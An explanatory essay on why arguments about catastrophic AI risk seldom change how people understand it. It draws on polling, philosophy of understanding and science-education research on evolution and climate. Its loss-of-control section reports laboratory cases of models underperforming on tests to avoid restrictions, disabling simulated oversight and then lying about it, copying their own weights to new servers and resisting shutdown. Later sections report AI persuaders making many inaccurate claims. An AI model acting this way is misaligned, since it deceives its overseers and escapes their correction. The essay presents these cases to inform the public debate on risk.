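# Why arguments about catastrophic AI risk often fail to change how people understand the problem

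## What is the case for catastrophic AI risk?

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction, permanent loss of human control or harm on a comparable scale. Some AI researchers, philosophers and heads of AI companies think this possibility deserves urgent attention, while others in the same professions think it is unlikely or poorly argued. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many prominent AI scientists and executives signed it. The statement doesn't give reasons, so readers have to look for them in longer works.

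One such work is 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, an introduction from a non-profit that gives career advice. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a more cautious account written for governments. It draws on more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. Both works deal at length with loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and people cannot easily regain it.

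### The loss-of-control argument

Reduced to its steps, the argument consists of five claims.

1. Developers are building systems that pursue goals, and these systems may come to surpass people. An early chatbot answered one question at a time. An AI agent receives an aim, makes a plan, acts through software tools and tries something else when a step fails. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before; by December the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Critics doubt that the trend will run on past human ability in every field, or that finishing long tasks amounts to having long-term goals.

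2. Training shapes how a system behaves without letting its designers choose its goals directly. Nobody writes a modern AI model line by line. Developers set up a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, give it text or tasks, score what it produces, and let an automatic procedure nudge the numbers towards better scores. They end up with whatever arrangement of numbers scored well, and they can neither fully predict nor fully control the behaviour that goes with it. Critics reply that indirect control may be control enough, since models that learn from human writing already register a good deal of what people want.

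3. The resulting goals may differ from the intended ones in ways that tests miss. The term for this is misalignment: an AI system pursuing aims that differ from those its developers or users intended. Sometimes the score is a poor stand-in for the aim. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, feedback on a model's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that it was correct, but no better at being correct. In other cases the system draws the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot, and when they moved the coin the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. No test with the coin in its usual place could have told "get the coin" from "go there". Models have also begun to recognise tests, and in some experiments they scored lower than usual on tests of ability after researchers told them that high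 scores would bring restrictions. Critics object that researchers built many of these cases on purpose, and that a flaw found in a laboratory is a flaw that developers can work on.

4. Many goals give a system reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown. This is instrumental convergence, the claim that many different final goals give an agent the same intermediate ones. A system that is switched off makes no progress on any task, so the claim requires neither malice nor a wish to live. There is some laboratory evidence, though it needs careful handling: models that researchers had told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then produced false statements about what they had done, but the instruction probably did much of the work. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for danger needs a strong version of the claim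 and that none of its leading defences establishes one.

5. A capable enough system could then escape correction. Correction here means noticing the problem, then retraining the system or turning it off. To escape it, a system would have to conceal what it was doing, work for long stretches unaided and keep running when people tried to stop it, for instance by copying itself to other computers. In one laboratory study a model did copy code and weights (the adjustable numbers), which researchers had presented as its own, to new servers. In February 2026 models still could not reliably manage key steps of doing this in the world, such as passing the identity checks for renting cloud computing. Critics doubt that any system could outmanoeuvre all the people, institutions and other AI systems ranged against it, or that people would grant it the access it needed.

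A person who rejects any one of these claims has a reason to reject the conclusion. For example, someone who thinks that training gives developers fine control over an AI's goals need not worry much about what badly chosen goals would lead to. The claims are also hedged with "may" and "could". *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents*, a summary by the research group AI Impacts, concludes that a closely related argument appears "suggestive but not watertight", which seems about right for the reasoning taken by itself.

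80,000 Hours also argues that people might build such systems without enough safeguards, despite knowing the risks. They might do so because early adopters could gain a lasting advantage, and safeguards take time and money. Bengio and colleagues note that firms may therefore come under pressure to spend less on limiting what a system can access and what it may do without permission. These limits matter because a customer service chatbot has few ways to cause a disaster, whatever its goals, while a system with unrestricted use of cloud computing has many more.

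The evidence for catastrophic AI risk has changed faster than the argument. 80,000 Hours published a mostly theoretical case in 2022 and has since replaced it with one that draws on experiments with actual models, as it explained in *New 80,000 Hours problem profile on the risks of power-seeking AI*. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control, partly because agents could not yet operate by themselves for long. Agents have improved so much since then that this part of the assessment is out of date. But researchers still cannot reliably say whether or how the behaviour they see in today's systems would grow into loss of control, and this broader judgement by Bengio and colleagues does not depend on how long agents can operate by themselves.

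In July 2026 a panel of 40 scientists published the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). According to the news outlet Rudaw, the panel warned that there is no scientific guarantee that AI will remain under human control, and found that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down. In its announcement, the United Nations (2026) stressed that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The two assessments are not fully independent, since Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal, chairs one and co-chairs the other.

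### Other routes to catastrophe

AI could cause a catastrophe even if no system has the wrong goals. The most familiar way is misuse, in which people use an obedient system to do enormous harm. Several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out, after testing, that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues also report growing evidence that AI is being used in real cyberattacks. The two categories can overlap, because somebody might deliberately instruct a system to escape human control, out of malice or because they believe it should be free.

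Humans could also lose influence gradually. Companies, governments and individuals would hand over one decision after another to AI systems that make them faster or better, until people could no longer take the decisions back. This could happen without any system rebelling and without any single event that looks like a disaster.

These routes have different remedies, and some are easier to understand than others. Misuse is easy to picture because it has a villain. Loss of control is harder because people have to follow a longer explanation about training and goals. Someone who says that AI could end humanity may be thinking of misuse, loss of control, or something they saw in a film.

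### What people agree to

In a 2023 Rethink Priorities poll, 59% of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on AI risk and 26% disagreed, according to the organisation's follow-up, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*.

Polls from the autumn of 2026 also find widespread worry. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 25% were not. Earlier that month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reported a survey of 2,140 adults by the polling centre AP-NORC, in which about eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human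 control and 64% thought the technology was developing too quickly.

These figures don't show a simple trend. In April 2023 YouGov found 46% of American adults very or somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. Quinnipiac's 73% is far higher, but Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially threaten" survival, which is a much easier thing to be concerned about. "Concerned" is also ambiguous, because a respondent may be reporting how likely the outcome seems or only how terrible it would be. YouGov's later comparison is more useful. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of concerned liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. If a technical argument were slowly reaching the whole public, we would expect concern to have risen among conservatives too.

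There are other signs that the agreement is thin. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported on a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June. In it, 27% said that human extinction because of AI was likely, yet only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. Many of the 27% may not treat extinction as a practical concern, as they would their rent, or voters may rank issues by what they expect politicians to fix. Quinnipiac University Poll asked which worried people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to do harm, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents. So a good part of the concern about survival probably has little to do with loss of control.

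Most people have heard of AI, but they can be familiar with it without having encountered any of the five claims. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February and found that 96% knew at least a little about AI. About half had heard a lot, compared with 26% in 2022. When asked what technology first came to mind, about three in ten named chatbots and roughly one in ten named robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*.

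All these questions measure acceptance, which is believing a claim whether or not one understands it. Understanding a claim means being able to explain it in one's own words, draw its consequences, apply it to a new case and say what would count against it. Rethink Priorities' second survey comes closest to testing this. The researchers put the sentence to new respondents and asked them to explain their answers. Many of those who agreed just restated their agreement. One wrote, "It has a lot of risk potential, so it should be taken seriously". These answers suggest that many respondents may not have had an argument in mind, but they are only weak evidence, because the researchers did not formally analyse them and people tend to write short answers in survey text boxes.

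The researchers sorted the comments from the 31% who disagreed into themes. The most common theme, in 36% of the comments, was that other problems mattered more. Some 23% denied that AI would cause extinction, and 22% said it was not a threat yet. A person could understand the whole argument and still hold any of these views. A smaller group, 9%, wrote that AI would stay under human control, and some of their reasons contradict the account of training above. "It will only do as programed", one respondent wrote. Another could not see why the computer running a dangerous AI "cannot just be shut off", and admitted not fully understanding the technology.

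### Misconceptions and missing facts

The respondent who thinks that an AI does only what its programmers wrote uses that idea to explain why software misbehaves (somebody made an error) and to predict what will help (finding the error and removing it). Researchers who study learning call this a misconception, meaning a mistaken idea that a person uses to explain and predict things, rather than just a missing fact.

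Many people who come home to a cold house turn the thermostat up to 30 degrees because they expect the room to warm faster. An ordinary on-off boiler heats at the same rate until the room reaches the set temperature, so a higher setting only keeps it running for longer. The mistake comes from an intuitive theory, an everyday causal account of some part of the world that people usually form before any teaching. Here, the theory is that a dial works like a tap, so turning it further lets more through. This theory is sensible, and it is correct for taps and gas rings.

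Telling such a person the boiler's output in kilowatts would supply a missing fact but wouldn't change how they use the dial. They need conceptual change, which is learning that reorganises existing ideas instead of adding facts to them. Here, that means understanding that the dial sets a target temperature at which the heating switches off. They would then also make different predictions about a thermostat in another house.

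Something similar may happen when people hear about AI. A person can learn that developers train a model on vast amounts of text, and assume that training is a more elaborate way of writing instructions. That person now knows more about AI but still expects it to do only what it was programmed to do.

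## How does understanding an argument differ from being persuaded by it?

Understanding an argument and accepting it can vary separately. Someone who thinks that training an AI is an elaborate way of writing instructions may still tell a pollster that AI could end humanity. Someone else may follow every step of the loss-of-control argument and say the idea is overblown. The table illustrates the four possible combinations with imaginary people.

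| | Accepts that AI could be catastrophic | Rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Understands the argument | Ruth tests software. She can explain how training might give a system the wrong goal, and why it would then have a reason to avoid shutdown. | Owen is an economist and an informed sceptic. He can set out all five claims, and thinks the fourth fails because few tasks reward a grab for resources. |
| Does not understand it | Gail pictures a film robot that wakes up one day and hates us. | Dennis thinks a computer can only do what somebody programmed it to do. |

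A pollster would count Ruth and Gail as agreeing, although they understand the argument very differently. Persuasion is a change in acceptance or attitude, whatever caused it, so an alarming advertisement that brought Dennis to Gail's view would persuade him without improving his understanding. Teaching someone the argument can also lead them to stop accepting its conclusion. If Gail learned that the argument doesn't need an AI to hate anyone, she might look at the real argument, find it weak and reject it, as Owen does.

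Owen can understand the argument without being convinced by it, though people who share Ruth's view may be tempted to deny this. If being unconvinced counted as a failure to understand, nobody could ever find a fault in the argument, and Owen could dismiss Ruth in the same way.

People are hard to sort by whether they understand or accept the argument, because both come in degrees. Someone may follow the account of training but not the step about instrumental convergence. Acceptance ranges from vague unease to a firm forecast, and many people have no opinion.

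### What philosophers mean by understanding

You can know it is raining by looking out of the window, even if you have no idea what causes rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) uses this example to show that you can know a fact in isolation, whereas understanding seems to involve connections. The philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig describes understanding as grasping how pieces of information about a subject explain and bear on one another. On this view, a person could know each of the five claims in the loss-of-control argument and still miss how they fit together. They might not see, for instance, that a system's reasons to avoid shutdown matter much more if its goals are wrong.

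"Grasping" is a vague word, and it's hard to tell from the outside whether someone has done it. Alison Hills, a philosopher who works on ethics and knowledge, argues that understanding why something is so consists of a set of abilities. Someone who understands can follow an explanation, give one in their own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons, and work out what follows when the reasons change slightly.

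One agent ignored a coin and went to the spot where the coin used to be. If I told a friend that this happened because the coin never moved during training, the friend would know the cause and could repeat it to others. A friend who also understood the explanation could work out that moving the coin during training would probably have helped. They might also expect similar trouble from a system that learned to spot tumours from scans in which all the ill patients came from one hospital.

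Some philosophers think that Hills separates understanding from knowledge too sharply. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* argues that moral understanding just is the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's account leaves out what people learn from their own experience. This objection seems stronger in ethics than in an argument about how training works, because suffering an injustice may teach a person something that no explanation could. Morita (2024) defends the distinction in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*, arguing that we judge whether people know something by how they came to believe it, but judge whether they understand it by what they have achieved. The dispute continues, but both sides could agree that the friend who can only repeat the sentence about the coin is missing something.

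Owen is hard to fit into Hills's account, because on that account a person can understand why something is so only if it is so. If AI is not dangerous, nobody can understand why it is dangerous, however well they explain it. Catherine Elgin allows that people can understand a subject through claims that are not strictly true, as chemists do when they reason about an ideal gas whose molecules take up no room. But endorsement also has a place in her account, as Gordon (2019) discusses in *Elgin on understanding*, and Owen doesn't endorse the case for AI risk.

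Owen understands an argument, which means that he sees how its reasons are supposed to support its conclusion. A historian of astronomy can understand the theory that the Sun goes round the Earth in the same way. She can explain why able people held it and work out what they would have predicted for a newly discovered planet, even though she doesn't believe the theory.

### Taking an expert's word

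Suppose that Moira, a busy nurse, believes the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction because she has read that many prominent AI scientists signed it. She can't explain how an AI might escape human control. The table puts her in the same box as Gail, which seems unfair, since Gail got her belief from a film and Moira got hers from people who study the subject.

Moira may well be doing the right thing. Nobody has time to work through the evidence on vaccines, bridges and pensions, and a person who refused to believe anything they couldn't explain would believe very little. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) makes a similar point in reply to Hills, who is suspicious of people who take their moral views from others. It grants that another person's word can give us at most knowledge, never understanding, but denies that this makes relying on it bad. The case for relying on others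 is stronger still on whether training gives developers control over a system's goals, because that is a factual question and some people know far more about it than Moira does. How much risk to accept for faster medical research is partly a moral question, so Hills's suspicion is more plausible there.

Experts on AI disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, so if Moira listens only to the people who signed the statement, she has in effect picked a side. She would do better to defer to the whole field, including the critics, and conclude that many well-informed people think the danger is serious and others don't. This is a weaker belief than the one she started with, but it may be enough to make her want governments to look into it.

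Even then, there is a lot Moira can't do. Suppose a company announces that its new model has passed every safety test. Ruth would ask whether the model could detect that it was being tested, because she knows why that would matter. Moira has to wait for somebody to tell her whether the news is reassuring, and if two experts disagree, she can only compare their credentials and motives. An expert could explain the reasons to her, but she would still have to see for herself that they support the conclusion.

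### A question that mixes knowledge with belief

Survey researchers met a version of this problem when they tried to measure what Americans know about evolution. In 2012 the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, tested two wordings of a true-or-false statement. NCSE, an organisation that defends the teaching of evolution, describes the experiment in *Evolution in Science and Engineering Indicators 2014*. Half of the respondents judged the statement that present-day humans developed from earlier animal species. The other half judged the same statement with the words "according to the theory of evolution" in front of it.

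Of those who heard the plain statement, 48% correctly answered "true", compared with 72% of those who heard the extra words, according to the National Science Foundation's *Science and Technology Public Attitudes and Understanding*. The groups were too large for chance to explain this gap. The National Science Board's *Correct answers to individual factual knowledge questions* (2020) lists 1,152 people who heard the plain version. Adding "according to astronomers" to a question about the Big Bang similarly raised correct answers from 39% to 60%.

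The obvious reading is that many Americans know what the theory of evolution is but don't believe it. When asked the plain question, they give their own view, and researchers count them as ignorant. A 2016 experiment fits this reading: 74% of respondents said that elephants descended from earlier species, but only 52% said the same of humans. The elephant statement gave no hint of what scientists think, so people seem to resist the idea mainly when it applies to themselves.

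But a respondent who knows nothing about evolution might also guess from the words "according to the theory of evolution" that the theory includes the statement. The National Science Board's *Testing Alternative Wording of the Big Bang and Evolution Questions* (2018) raises this worry and offers a check. If the extra words merely helped people guess, answers to the longer question should be a weaker indicator of general science knowledge, but they were a stronger one. People who got the longer version right scored about 1.7 points higher on a nine-question science quiz than people who got it wrong, compared with a difference of 1.1 points for the plain version and 1 point for the version about elephants. Some people were probably guessing, but guessing is unlikely to explain most of the gap in correct answers.

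Neither version of the question tests understanding, because a person can correctly answer "true" without knowing how natural selection works. The Cultural Cognition Project, a research group led by the legal scholar Dan Kahan, reports no measurable correlation between whether people say they believe in evolution and how well they understand its basics. Kahan attributes this largely to group identity.

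Polls on AI risk have the same weakness, but it may skew their results in the opposite direction. The plain question about evolution makes people look less informed than they are, because some who know the theory don't accept it. A question about whether AI threatens humanity could make people look more informed than they are, because it's easy to agree with a serious-sounding statement. Adding "according to researchers who worry about AI" would help separate knowledge from belief, but it would show only whether respondents know what those researchers conclude, which most newspaper readers could probably guess. Pollsters would have to ask respondents for the researchers' reasons to find out whether they know them.

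### Persuasion without accuracy

There is also good evidence that what changes people's minds can be largely unrelated to whether the claims they hear are true. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 AI models. The models had instructions to persuade them to take a particular stance on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who had not had a persuasive conversation.

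The researchers randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies. Supplying facts and evidence worked better than storytelling or appealing to the listener's moral values. Models told to use information moved opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could.

However, the facts were often wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues had another AI model check 466,769 claims, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. They found that 81% of the claims were accurate. But one of the most persuasive models, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, got only 62% right when told to use information, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers also estimated that combining all the most persuasive settings would move opinion by 15.9 points, and that 30% of the claims would be inaccurate.

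When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate and no more persuasive, so the results don't show that lies work better than the truth. Persuasion was associated with the number of claims, and the false ones look like a by-product of producing so many. A participant whose rating rose by ten points might have heard a sound case or a bad one, and we can't tell which from the rating alone.

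In a follow-up study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with human persuaders, including professional canvassers and world-champion debaters, on ten questions of British policy. The models were more persuasive. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and their advantage over the debaters disappeared when the researchers limited them to human message lengths and speeds. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted success better than the number of accurate claims did.

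The participants were poor judges of accuracy. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with a feeling of having learned a lot as accurate ones were, and how much a persuader got wrong had almost no relationship to whether the listener suspected lying. Philosophers of science have long suspected that people can feel they understand something when they don't. Carl Hempel warned in the 1960s that a poor explanation can leave people satisfied, and Henk de Regt later argued that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for actual understanding.

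Most of the persuasion also wore off. When the researchers followed up five to ten months later, the effect of talking to an AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A change of opinion doesn't reliably lead to action, either. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI conversations made people more willing to sign real petitions, but the conversations that changed attitudes most didn't produce the most signatures. People's reports of having learned something were correlated with changes in attitude but not with signing.

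The truth does seem to have some advantage. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) found that models could strengthen belief in conspiracy theories when researchers told them to mislead, but very large changes of mind were more common when the models argued against the theories. Perhaps a good explanation can affect a listener in ways that a bad one can't.

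Judging by the published results, the experiments measured what participants thought and felt, but not whether they could explain the case, so they don't show that the people who changed their minds had failed to understand it. Some may have understood it very well. But 37 claims are a lot to take in during a chat of about 15 minutes, and a listener might miss the connections between pieces of information that Kvanvig describes.

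### Four signs of understanding

A feeling of having learned something and a change of opinion are therefore both poor guides to whether a person understands the case for AI risk. The four abilities that define understanding are better signs of it. Hills's account supports the first three, and the fourth is worth requiring because informed people dispute the argument. A single sign isn't enough, because people can memorise an answer to any one question. The claim that an AI system might resist being switched off can illustrate each of the four.

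1. Explain. The person can say in their own words why a system with no fear of death might still act to prevent a shutdown. Repeating the phrase "instrumental convergence" doesn't count.
2. Infer. They can work out what follows from the claim, for example that giving a system a harmless goal would not by itself remove its reason to stay switched on.
3. Apply to a new case. Given a system that they haven't heard about, such as one that runs a warehouse and is due for replacement, they can say what the argument would lead us to expect, and why.
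4. State the strongest objection. They can give one that a well-informed critic would recognise, such as Thorstad's doubts about the strong version of instrumental convergence. Ruth has to be able to do this as well as Owen, and she doesn't have to agree with it.

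## Why do misconceptions about evolution and climate survive good teaching?

Researchers have tested abilities like these far more thoroughly in science education than in debates about AI. Evolution and climate change are useful comparisons because many people have had lessons on them and still explain them wrongly. But scientists have settled the basics of both subjects, so a student's mistake about natural selection doesn't cast doubt on the theory. The case for AI risk isn't settled in the same way, and when it fails to change how someone understands the problem, the argument itself may be wrong.

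### Four theories of conceptual change

In 1982 the education researcher George Posner and three colleagues proposed that students change their minds much as scientists do. Scientists give up a theory when it runs into problems and a better one is available. Similarly, a student must become dissatisfied with the old idea, and the new idea must make sense, seem plausible and help solve problems that the old one couldn't. People who turn the thermostat up to 30 degrees to heat a room faster rarely become dissatisfied with their theory that the dial works like a tap, because the room does get warm and hardly anyone times it.

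Critics complained that this account makes students sound too much like scientists, when many students mainly want to pass the exam. The psychologist Michelene Chi places the difficulty in the idea itself, which she thinks people often put in the wrong category. Many learners treat heat as a substance that flows in and out of objects, whereas physicists treat it as a process that involves moving molecules. The facts that metal conducts heat and wool keeps it in are both consistent with heat being a substance, so learning more facts like these won't help. The learner has to move heat into a different category, which they may not have yet.

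Stella Vosniadou, who studies how children learn science, gives more weight to what learners take for granted. She and the psychologist William Brewer asked children about the shape of the Earth. Small children can see that the ground is flat, and they know that things fall if nothing holds them up. When adults tell them that the Earth is round, they have to reconcile this with what they already believe. Some decided that it was round like a pancake. Others described a hollow ball with people living on a flat floor inside. Vosniadou regards these as synthetic models, which children form when they accept what adults tell them but interpret it to fit the framework they already have.

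Andrea diSessa doubts that learners have anything as orderly as a framework. He thinks they have many small, loosely connected expectations from everyday life, for example that more effort brings more result, or that a source has a stronger effect on things close to it. When asked why summer is hot, many people answer that the Earth is nearer to the Sun then, though it is farthest away in early July. On diSessa's account, many of them had no theory of the seasons until somebody asked. They made up an answer on the spot from the expectation that being closer to a source of heat makes things hotter, which works well for bonfires.

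Vosniadou's theory predicts that a learner will make the same kind of mistake on question after question, because one framework lies behind all the answers. If diSessa is right, small changes in a question should often produce a different answer. The evidence on evolution mostly supports Vosniadou, while the evidence on climate is more favourable to diSessa.

### A species that changes because it needs to

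Imagine a species of woodpecker with beaks that average one inch. Its only food is an insect that lives about an inch and a half under the bark. By chance, some birds have slightly longer beaks. They reach more insects, so they tend to raise more chicks, and because chicks resemble their parents, the next generation has more long-beaked birds. Over many generations, the average beak gets longer. Many short-beaked birds go hungry along the way, and no bird grows a longer beak because it needs one.

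Shtulman (2006), in *Qualitative differences between naïve and scientific theories of evolution*, put a question about these imaginary birds to 42 high school and college students and three biologists. He asked whether the offspring of any two of them would probably have a longer beak than its parents, a shorter one, or either with equal chance. The last answer is right, because mutations occur at random, whatever the bird needs. Some 42% chose it and gave that reason. Another 36% chose the longer beak, arguing that the birds needed it to survive. (The percentages for this and the next three tasks include the biologists, so the students did slightly worse.)

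In another task, participants shaded rows of moths to show how a population had darkened during the nineteenth century. In Darwin's theory, dark moths start out rare and become common, so the rows in between should contain a mixture. Only 22% drew something like this, while 47% drew the whole species turning darker together. The remaining drawings were unclear.

Shtulman also tested whether people could recognise selection in a new setting. A youth basketball team had won more games than the season before, and participants had to pick the explanation most like Darwin's. About half chose the correct answer, that more people had tried out for the same number of places. The others chose explanations in which the players had changed, by growing taller, gaining experience or practising harder.

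Part of this error seems to come from essentialism, the belief that each species has a hidden inner nature that makes its members look and behave as they do. Children as young as four seem to hold this belief, and researchers have found it in several cultures. The belief is useful, since one sting can teach somebody to avoid all wasps. But it also encourages people to ignore the differences between individual wasps, and natural selection can't work without such differences. If all woodpeckers share one nature, evolution has to be a change in that nature, and the change should appear in every bird at once.

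Essentialism doesn't explain why beaks should get longer rather than shorter, so people explain the change by its purpose. Young children say that it rains so that flowers can drink, and adults still say that ears are for hearing. Purpose does explain a corkscrew, because somebody designed it to pull corks. But when people explain woodpeckers this way, they treat a benefit as a cause and conclude that longer beaks appear because they would help. In Shtulman's study, participants who pictured whole species changing used phrases such as "need to" and "in order to" three times as often as those who understood selection. These phrases alone don't prove a misunderstanding, since Darwin used similar language.

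Someone who combines the two beliefs will also misunderstand extinction. If species change when they need to, they should seldom die out. When participants arranged fossil bacteria into a family tree, 40% drew no branches that died out.

Participants reasoned fairly consistently across the test's six topics, which ranged from moths to the breeding of maize. In 89% of cases, a participant used the same kind of reasoning, right or wrong, on at least four of the six. Vosniadou's theory predicts this consistency. A defender of diSessa could reply that every question was about evolution, so the same expectation, that things change when they need to, might have come to mind each time. Shtulman concedes that few of the students would have thought about these problems before, and that those who misunderstood selection rarely settled on a single account of how the change happened. He calls their beliefs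 a theory only in the sense that they fit together.

A middle group of 15 participants helps explain why good teaching can fail. Eleven of them picked the selection explanation on at least three of five puzzles like the one about basketball, so they had learned something. But on variation, domestication, the origin of new species and extinction, they did not do significantly better than the 19 who understood least. Shtulman suggests that they had learned "survival of the fittest" and fitted it into their old picture, much as some children fitted a flat floor into a round Earth. A teacher could correctly say that a species adapted to its environment, and these students could agree while imagining every animal in the species changing. Only eight of the 42 students reasoned like the biologists across the whole test.

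Few of the students rejected evolution. Shtulman asked them to answer according to Darwin's theory, whether or not they believed it, and 95% agreed that species had changed over time. Those who understood natural selection did not accept it significantly more than those who didn't, although a study this small could have missed a modest difference. A lack of lessons can't explain all the errors either. Of the 19 participants who understood least, only nine said they had not taken a class or read a book that explained natural selection sufficiently.

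The biases behind the error also appear early in life. Kelemen, Emmons and colleagues (2014), in *Young Children Can Be Taught Basic Natural Selection Using a Picture-Storybook Intervention*, trace misconceptions about natural selection to biases that preschoolers already have. A teenager who first studies Darwin in biology class may have spent ten years explaining animals in another way.

### The climate bathtub

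Carbon dioxide builds up in the air the way water builds up in a bath when the tap runs faster than the drain empties it. Emissions are the tap, and the oceans and plants that absorb carbon dioxide are the drain. The amount in the air after some years equals the starting amount plus each year's difference between emissions and removal.

Suppose the air holds 850 billion tonnes of carbon, people add 10 billion a year, and oceans and plants remove 5 billion. These round numbers are close to the real ones. The table shows the carbon in the air, in billions of tonnes, for four choices about emissions.

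| Yearly emissions | Yearly removal | In the air after 10 years | In the air after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at 10 | 5 | 900 | 950 |
| Fall at once to 8 | 5 | 880 | 910 |
| Fall at once to 5 | 5 | 850 | 850 |
| Fall at once to 3 | 5 | 830 | 810 |

Holding emissions steady at 10 billion tonnes a year lets the total climb by 50 billion tonnes every decade. Cutting emissions by a fifth only slows the climb. The total stops rising when emissions have halved, and it falls only if they drop further. (Real removal rates change with the amount in the air, but the table keeps them fixed to make the sums simple.) Government debt works the same way, since a smaller deficit still adds to the debt.

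Sterman and Booth Sweeney (2007), in *Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change*, tested whether 212 graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology could work this out. Three-fifths had degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and most of the others had trained in economics. The students read an account of how carbon dioxide accumulates, taken from a summary that climate scientists had written for policymakers. They also learned that emissions were about twice the rate of removal.

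Each student then received a scenario in which carbon dioxide rose gradually to 400 parts per million and levelled off by 2100. (The real figure passed 400 in the mid-2010s.) They sketched the removal they expected, then the emissions that would produce this result. A correct sketch has emissions falling until they equal removal, just as the water in a bath stops rising when it drains as fast as it comes in. But 84% of the students drew lines that broke the rules of accumulation, and nearly two-thirds thought that carbon dioxide could level off while emissions stayed above removal.

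Most of them seem to have copied the shape of the carbon dioxide graph, which rose and flattened, when they drew emissions. This reasoning makes delay look sensible, because if steady emissions kept carbon dioxide steady, governments could wait for clear signs of serious damage and cap emissions then. Sterman and Booth Sweeney suggest that such misconceptions may explain weak support for climate policy better than doubts about the science or indifference to the future. A sketching task can't establish that, and political identity plainly matters too.

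Researchers disagree about what kind of mistake this is. Cronin and colleagues ran a series of experiments with simpler problems and concluded that failing to understand accumulation is a fundamental error of reasoning. It persisted when they varied how they presented the problem and how motivated people were. *Stock-flow failure can be explained by the task design* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from an experiment with 277 people aged 18 to 75. It attributes most of the failure to the format of the earlier tasks, and reports that slight changes in format significantly reduced errors, while changes in subject matter did not.

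Sterner, Adawi and colleagues (2019), in *Knowing how and knowing when*, offer a way to reconcile these results. They studied 214 people on an open online course and found that they performed very differently on tasks that looked much alike. They distinguish knowing how accumulation works from knowing when to use that knowledge, and people often lacked the second. This seems right. An MIT engineer knows that a bath can't fill forever without overflowing, but may not think of a bath when looking at a graph of carbon dioxide.

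The bathtub error therefore looks less like an intuitive theory than the woodpecker error does. These students already had the right idea among others, and their answers changed with the format of the task, as diSessa's theory predicts. A climate course could teach the carbon cycle very well and still leave the error in place if it never prompted students to connect emissions with the bathtub.

### Old ideas beside new ones

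Both kinds of error suggest that teaching fails because students never take in the new idea, or never think to use it. But old ideas also seem to cause trouble for people who have learned the science and can state it correctly. *Ghosts of Theories Past* (Shtulman and Valcarcel, 2011) points out that, under theories such as Chi's and Vosniadou's, learners who have reorganised their ideas should no longer have access to the old ones. The study tested this with a timed quiz.

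Researchers asked 65 students to judge 200 statements as true or false, as quickly as they could without losing accuracy. Half of the statements had the same answer in science and in everyday intuition, such as "The moon revolves around the Earth". The others had different answers, such as "The Earth revolves around the sun", which is true even though the sun appears to move. The researchers matched the two kinds of statement for grammar and length. If the students had fully replaced their childhood ideas, they should have taken about the same time to judge both kinds.

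Students took an average of 3.3 seconds to respond to statements that agreed with intuition and 3.8 seconds to respond to counterintuitive ones. They also made more mistakes on the counterintuitive statements, getting 71% right on questions about the body and living things, compared with 94% of the intuitive ones. On evolution they got only 47% of the counterintuitive statements right, slightly below chance, so many of them had probably never learned the theory properly. But in most subject areas the delay remained when the researchers counted only correct answers, so something slowed students down even when they gave the scientific answer.

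In 2012 the same researchers published a larger version with 150 students and 200 statements. According to Scientific American's *Your Scientific Reasoning Is More Flawed Than You Think*, students took almost half a second longer on the counterintuitive statements. Occidental College, where the study took place, quotes the study's conclusion that scientific knowledge "serves to mask, rather than replace, one's initial intuitions".

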